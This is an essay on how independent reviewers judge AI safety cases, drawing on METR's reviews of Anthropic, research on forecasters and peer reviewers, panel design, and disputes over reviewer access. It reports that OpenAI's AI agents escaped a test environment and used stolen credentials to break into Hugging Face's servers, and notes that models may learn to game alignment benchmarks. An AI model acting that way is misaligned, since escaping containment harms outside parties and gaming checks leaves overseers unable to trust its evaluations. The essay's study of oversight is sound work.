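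The public statement may have been literally true, so a reviewer who only looked for false sentences would have passed it. But it sounded more certain than the evidence allowed, and a reader could not have discovered this without the private version.

METR's own estimate was uncertain too. In a companion paper, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of its team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In METR's main analysis, scores on a combined benchmark were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had doubled its pace without either making a mistake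 in reasoning. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) also leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

METR discounted weak evidence whether it suggested high or low AI capability, which is one encouraging sign that it was judging evidence and not just being suspicious. It first gave little weight to a survey in which Anthropic's employees said that Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher. Later, employees said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average, and METR treated this as very loose evidence too.

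Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In an amended IPO filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about the July models.

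### The flaws that nobody found

One serious flaw in the February report emerged only later. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web reported that these filters had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic had not noticed this when it wrote the report. It disclosed the gap in August and withdrew its earlier, more reassuring verdict.

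METR had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so it can't be said to have overlooked this. But even a careful reading might not have revealed the problem. Like the broken scoring script in the case for the coding assistant, the fault was in the company's systems, not its reasoning. A reviewer would have had to ask for proof that the filters were on everywhere, and someone at Anthropic would have had to check.

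Nobody knows how many other flaws reviewers missed, because a real safety case, unlike the *BMJ*'s test papers, doesn't come with a list of its flaws. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case published a long list of objections, but they may have found nearly all of its flaws or only a small fraction.

False rejections are just as hard to count. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion all five times. If the risk was low each time, METR was right to agree, but a reviewer who always agreed would have the same record. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control.

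Reviewers could estimate how many flaws they are missing by comparing two readers' findings, much as biologists estimate a fish population by tagging one catch and checking what share of a second catch has tags. Two of Greenwell and colleagues' readers separately flagged 15 and 18 fallacies in the same safety case, but only four fallacies were on both lists. The first reader had found 4 of the second reader's 18, or 22%. If that reader's 15 were also 22% of all the fallacies, the safety case contained about 68. The two readers found 29 between them, so they would have missed about 39.

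This estimate is very rough. The two readers counted repeated mistakes differently, which reduces the overlap and inflates the total. Some of the flagged passages may also have been good reasoning. But if both readers were blind to the same kind of flaw, the estimate of missed flaws could be too low. Still, the calculation takes almost no extra work when reviewers write separate lists before they talk, as Google DeepMind's reviewers did. If their lists hardly overlap, they have good reason to keep looking.

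## Who should judge whether an AI system is safe to deploy?

An organisation that wants better safety reviewers can train the people it has or choose better people. Training has mostly had modest effects, and reviewers in the *BMJ* trial differed from one another much more than training changed them. Choosing better people could therefore achieve more, if the organisation can identify good reviewers. Forecasting researchers have tried both training and selection in the same competition.

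### What worked for forecasters

In 2011 an American intelligence research agency began a tournament in which five university-based teams competed to predict world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to get training or not, and to work alone or in a team. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of these experiments.

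The training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website, but each made their own forecasts. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, into five teams of their own. They called these people superforecasters.

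The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The table shows scores from the second year, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of each question. The last column shows the probability someone would have to put on the right answer every time to get each score.

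| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Equivalent probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.39 | 56% |
| Alone, trained | 0.36 | 58% |
| In a team, untrained | 0.32 | 60% |
| In a team, trained | 0.28 | 63% |
| Superforecasters | 0.19 | 69% |

Teamwork improved scores about twice as much as training did, though teams also got some extra instruction in how to work together. The benefit of training was small but lasting. In each of the tournament's four years, people who had trained for an hour or less scored 6% to 12% better than people who had not trained. Experience alone did little, since returning forecasters were not significantly better than newcomers.

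The superforecasters easily beat everyone else, but unlike the ordinary teams, they had the best records, worked with others who did too, and put in far more effort, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6. Mellers and colleagues didn't leave any top performers in ordinary teams for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from selection alone.

Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, report that superforecasters' scores did not slip back towards the average for two years in a row. Luck contributes to any top score, so some slippage was likely, and its absence suggests that skill mattered a great deal. But the boost from working together could have hidden a decline. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) provides better evidence for lasting skill. It covers 743 forecasters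 and 199 events, and found that individual differences in skill were surprisingly consistent over time.

The Good Judgment Project found its best forecasters by having everyone forecast and scoring the results. An employer could not have picked them reliably from a description. Cognitive ability predicted accuracy, but ability, motivation, training and practice together explained only 10% to 20% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters over the four years.

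### Why a CV is a poor guide

Peer review offers a more direct test of whether credentials identify good reviewers. Editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* rate every review from 1 to 5. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the ratings of 2,856 reviews with what their 306 reviewers said about their careers. More than half had formal training in critical appraisal, and 31% had a degree in epidemiology or statistics.

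Neither qualification reliably predicted better reviews, and neither did academic rank. Reviewers who worked at a university hospital, and those who had finished training less than ten years earlier, tended to write slightly better reviews. A statistical model using every characteristic had an area under the curve of 0.53 for separating excellent reviews from satisfactory ones. Given one review of each kind, it would pick the excellent one 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

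This study probably understates the value of qualifications, because the journal had already stopped using people who regularly wrote poor reviews, and 93% of the reviews in the study were satisfactory or better. Training in statistics might be more useful for telling competent reviewers from incompetent ones than for ranking the competent ones. The editors also rated each review's general quality rather than counting the errors it caught.

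Earlier studies agree on little except that younger reviewers and those at universities tend to do better. In one that Callaham and Tercier describe, a reviewer who was under 40, worked at a leading institution, was personally known to the editor and did not know who had written the paper had an 87% chance of producing a good review, compared with 7% for a reviewer with none of these characteristics. But only 4% of reviewers met all four conditions, and three editors did all the rating on an untested scale. Another study found that reviewers with high rank and a reputation as leaders in their field wrote proportionally the fewest good reviews. A board that chooses eminent people for its safety panel may therefore not get good reviews.

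Callaham and Tercier conclude that since journals can't predict who will review well, they should routinely rate the reviews people write.

### Comparing the two

Whether selection beats training depends on how well the test predicts later performance. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose an organisation tests candidates and keeps the best fifth. If skill follows a bell curve and the test measures it perfectly, the people chosen will on average be about 1.4 standard deviations above the average candidate. Real test scores are partly luck, so the gain must be multiplied by the correlation between scores and later performance. It falls to 0.7 standard deviations with a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.28 with a correlation of 0.2.

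Training in the *BMJ* trial improved performance by about half a standard deviation at first and 0.3 later. Selecting reviewers with a test would match that if test scores had a correlation of about 0.21 to 0.36 with reviewing performance, which is not demanding. But nobody has measured this correlation for safety reviewers, and information from a CV might not predict performance that well. Selection also requires five candidates for every post, which may be hard to find in a field as small as AI safety. An organisation with enough candidates can select people and then train them.

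### Why safety reviewers seldom get a score

Forecasters find out how accurate their predictions were. Questions in the tournament stayed open for 102 days on average, and the typical participant answered 65 of them in the second year. Mellers and colleagues compare their forecasters to meteorologists and expert bridge players, who also make well-calibrated predictions and get clear, repeated feedback.

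A safety reviewer may judge only a few systems a year, and even a bad reviewer will usually have a clean record. If a reviewer approves 50 systems that each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there is about a 60% chance that none of them will cause one. When the reviewer rejects a system, the developer doesn't release it, so nobody learns whether it would have been safe. As with the coding assistant, a system can also turn out harmless even though the argument for it was bad.

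Reviewers could in principle be scored against milder signs of trouble instead of catastrophes. But Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether good results on alignment benchmarks are real or whether training has taught the models to game those benchmarks. She thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety.

A single outcome, even a clear one, is weak evidence of whether training improves judgment. One question in the tournament was whether a government's forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the rate of such clashes over past periods of that length, and gradually lowered their estimates. Then, in December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question and untrained people working alone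 scored 1.31, where higher is worse. Judged on this question alone, training would seem to have made forecasts worse. The true pattern was visible only across many questions. Real safety cases will not provide enough outcomes to show such a pattern, so reviewers need practice cases with known flaws.

### How many reviewers, and which ones

Suppose each reviewer catches a third of the errors in a safety case, which is about what trained reviewers managed on the second paper in the *BMJ* trial. If reviewers work independently, three of them will all miss a given error with probability (2/3)³, or 30%, so a panel of three catches 70% of errors. A panel of six catches 91%. But if all the reviewers miss the same errors, a panel of any size catches only a third.

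Real panels fall somewhere in between, depending partly on who is chosen. Suppose a safety case contains equal numbers of statistical, machine learning and security errors. A specialist who catches 80% of the errors in their own field and 10% of the others again catches an average of a third of all the errors.

| Panel | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Six reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All miss the same errors | 33% | 33% | 33% |
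| Specialists in the same field | 33% | 51% | 65% |
| Generalists working independently | 33% | 70% | 91% |
| Specialists spread evenly over the three fields | 33% | 84% | 97% |

Every reviewer in the table is equally good alone, but three specialists from different fields outperform six from the same field. They also outperform independent generalists, because each specialist is strong where the others are weak. So an organisation that picks the three highest scorers on a test could end up with a worse panel than one that picks the best person in each of three fields. The calculation assumes that someone has correctly guessed which kinds of error to expect. Even a varied panel will miss an omitted hazard if none of its members thinks to ask about it.

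Panels also collect false objections. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of sound arguments and any one of them can block a release, three reviewers will block 27% of sound arguments and six will block 47%. Requiring a majority to block would prevent most of these errors, but it would also miss most of the flaws that at least one reviewer spotted. If three independent reviewers each have a one-third chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least two spot it is only 26%, which is worse than relying on one reviewer. Voting helps when most people are more likely to be right than wrong, but a reviewer who has found a real flaw knows something the others don't. It is better to pool all the objections and check each on its merits.

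Pooling catches more errors if reviewers write down their objections before they talk. Suppose three generalists discuss the case first, and on half of the errors the other two adopt the first speaker's view. The panel then catches 52% of the errors instead of 70%. Google DeepMind's reviewers avoided this influence by reading the case alone first.

In the forecasting results, people in teams did better than people who worked alone. Those scores are averages of individual forecasts, so they show that teammates made each other more accurate, not that a team's combined view beats the combined view of the same number of people working separately. In the first year, people who worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts did better than those who saw nothing, and worse than those who could discuss their reasons. Discussion evidently helps people share information. A panel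 can have that benefit and keep its members' separate findings if they reach those findings before the discussion.

### A way to staff a review

An organisation could combine all this into the following procedure. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, and there is little evidence for some steps.

1. **Test candidates on arguments with known flaws, and include sound ones.** Experts could write short safety cases in two versions, one sound and one with a planted flaw, and give each candidate a mixture without saying how many are flawed. The flaws should include missing hazards and evidence from the wrong conditions, which reviewers often overlook. The test also has to be long. Someone who really catches 60% of flawed arguments has a 17% chance of catching at least eight out of ten, but less than a 1% chance of catching at least 32 out of 40. Dozens of realistic cases would be expensive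 to write, and people who do well on short ones may not do well on a document of 186 pages.

2. **Score both kinds of error.** Suppose one candidate catches 80% of the flawed arguments but rejects 60% of the sound ones, and another catches 60% and rejects 10%. The first has the better detection rate, but d′ is about 0.6 for the first and 1.5 for the second. If the second candidate became strict enough to catch 80% as well, they would reject only about a quarter of the sound arguments. An organisation can ask a reviewer to be stricter much more easily than it can make one more discerning.

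3. **Retest people on new material.** Some of the top scorers will have been lucky, and a second test shows which ones. Skill may also fade. Science News' *Peer review* reports a later analysis by Callaham of everyone who had reviewed more than one paper for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* between 1994 and 2008. Reviewers got worse with experience, and differed mainly in how quickly they declined. They may have become busier or more bored, and safety reviewers could too.

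4. **Allow enough time.** The evidence for this is surprisingly mixed. In a study of 420 *BMJ* manuscripts that Callaham and Tercier describe, the time reviewers said they had spent did not predict the quality of their reviews. But slow reviewers may be slow because they find the work hard, so this doesn't show that a good reviewer can safely be rushed. Superforecasters returned to each question again and again, and people who reread proofs or rechecked their ratings of arguments improved a good deal. Even four person-months left Google DeepMind's reviewers with loose ends.

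5. **Separate the author from the judge.** *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites developers' confirmation bias and conflicting incentives as reasons for this. Both are plausible, but they come from general knowledge about people and not from experiments with safety cases. The author should still be available to answer questions, because reviewers otherwise waste time working out what the case means.

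6. **Decide beforehand who bears the burden of proof.** Reviewers will often finish unsure, and somebody has to say what happens then. The answer depends on the cost of each mistake. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the system should be released only if the chance that it is unsafe is below about 1%. An argument that merely leaves reviewers undecided would then fail. Settling this in advance makes it harder for a company to relax the standard when a launch date is close.

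The last step also means deciding what the developer has to prove. Google DeepMind has written that deciding whether a harm counts as severe is "the purview of society", not the company. The reviewers of its safety case replied that society has not agreed on an answer, so the developer has to state which harms its argument covers. They also wanted the developer to state when the case would expire. Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposed to lack certain skills, such as understanding its own situation, but these partly overlap with skills that make a product useful, so the developer was actively working on improvements that would undermine its own safety case.

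### Who decides now

AI companies currently decide for themselves whether their systems are safe to deploy. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which decides. A board committee oversees the process. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves the decision to internal governance bodies.

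At each company, the people who judge the safety case work for the organisation that wrote it. Outsiders contribute evidence but have no vote. OpenAI, for example, describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation" and says their findings help inform its deployment decisions. It also sets the terms on which they can publish.

The law mostly requires developers to assess and report risks. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, to summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. As passed, neither law requires a developer to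 get anyone's approval before releasing a model.

Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) went further in a letter about OpenAI, arguing for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing". For now, companies have made a voluntary pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Under a pledge like this, they can still choose the evaluator and negotiate the terms.

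The choice of reviewer matters because reviewers differ in strictness. If five firms are each 20% likely to pass a particular flawed safety case, and their verdicts are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one will pass it. A developer that can approach all five and publish only the best result gains about the same advantage as one that submits 50 drafts to a single reviewer. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the reviewer or by requiring developers to disclose every review they commission.

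### Access, redaction and payment

An outside reviewer needs the developer's cooperation to see anything that isn't public, and the terms have varied a lot, even between the same reviewer and company. When Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report, Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it, but did neither. METR made small changes, mostly to wording, in response to Anthropic's comments, and says none affected its conclusions. Still, a reviewer who knows that the company can suppress a review may write a gentler one, and readers can't detect that.

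METR had better terms for its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on what was missing. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public knows from this table that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

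Readers of such a review must take part of it on trust, but they can see which part. METR (2026) went a little further in its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the unredacted report and judged the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. This is a useful compromise when some information is dangerous to publish, because an outsider checks that the company is not using security as an excuse to hide embarrassing evidence.

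In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the team's six members received company computers and desks, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Reviewers with this kind of access could find faults like the coding assistant's broken scoring script.

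Other developers have also given outside reviewers access, though for a narrower exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. A reviewer who sees several companies' systems can compare them and depends less on staying friendly with any one company.

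Payment is the most obvious threat to independence. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no money for its research assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, which it mostly used to analyse data. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, so somebody else had to pay for it. This arrangement may be hard to sustain if every major release needs a review of this depth.

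A reviewer who takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. METR can't assess the next Anthropic model in the same depth unless Anthropic gives it that access again. Closer access is also risky, because reviewers who share an office with the staff they assess may come to share their assumptions. Legal rights of access would solve the first problem. To address the second, the reviewers' organisation could rotate them or have a colleague who has never worked at the company read their draft.

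### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also rely on people inside the company to explain the material under review. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how safe it is for employees to give such explanations.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In early October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The third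 person dismissed, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI says it dismissed them for a breach of trust. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. It has not published the details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

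The three dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI gave its reason only verbally, citing how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang says OpenAI cited Wang's access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting work and failed to remove when Wang asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. In a joint letter, they deny leaking concerns to the press about how hard it is to monitor OpenAI's new Astra model. They write that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also say they fear OpenAI will use the dismissals to end METR's work or restrict its access.

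Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, and it may have good reasons not to publish the evidence. But the three may have done what their jobs required, and OpenAI may have disliked the result. Either way, the effect on other employees may be similar, because they don't know exactly what the three did wrong. Someone who isn't sure which documents they may show a reviewer will probably show fewer.

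A company and its reviewer could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before the review starts, on what staff may share and who decides doubtful cases. Employees who follow the agreement could then cite it to defend their decisions. Giving the reviewer direct access to records would also help, since the reviewer would depend less on any one employee's willingness to talk.
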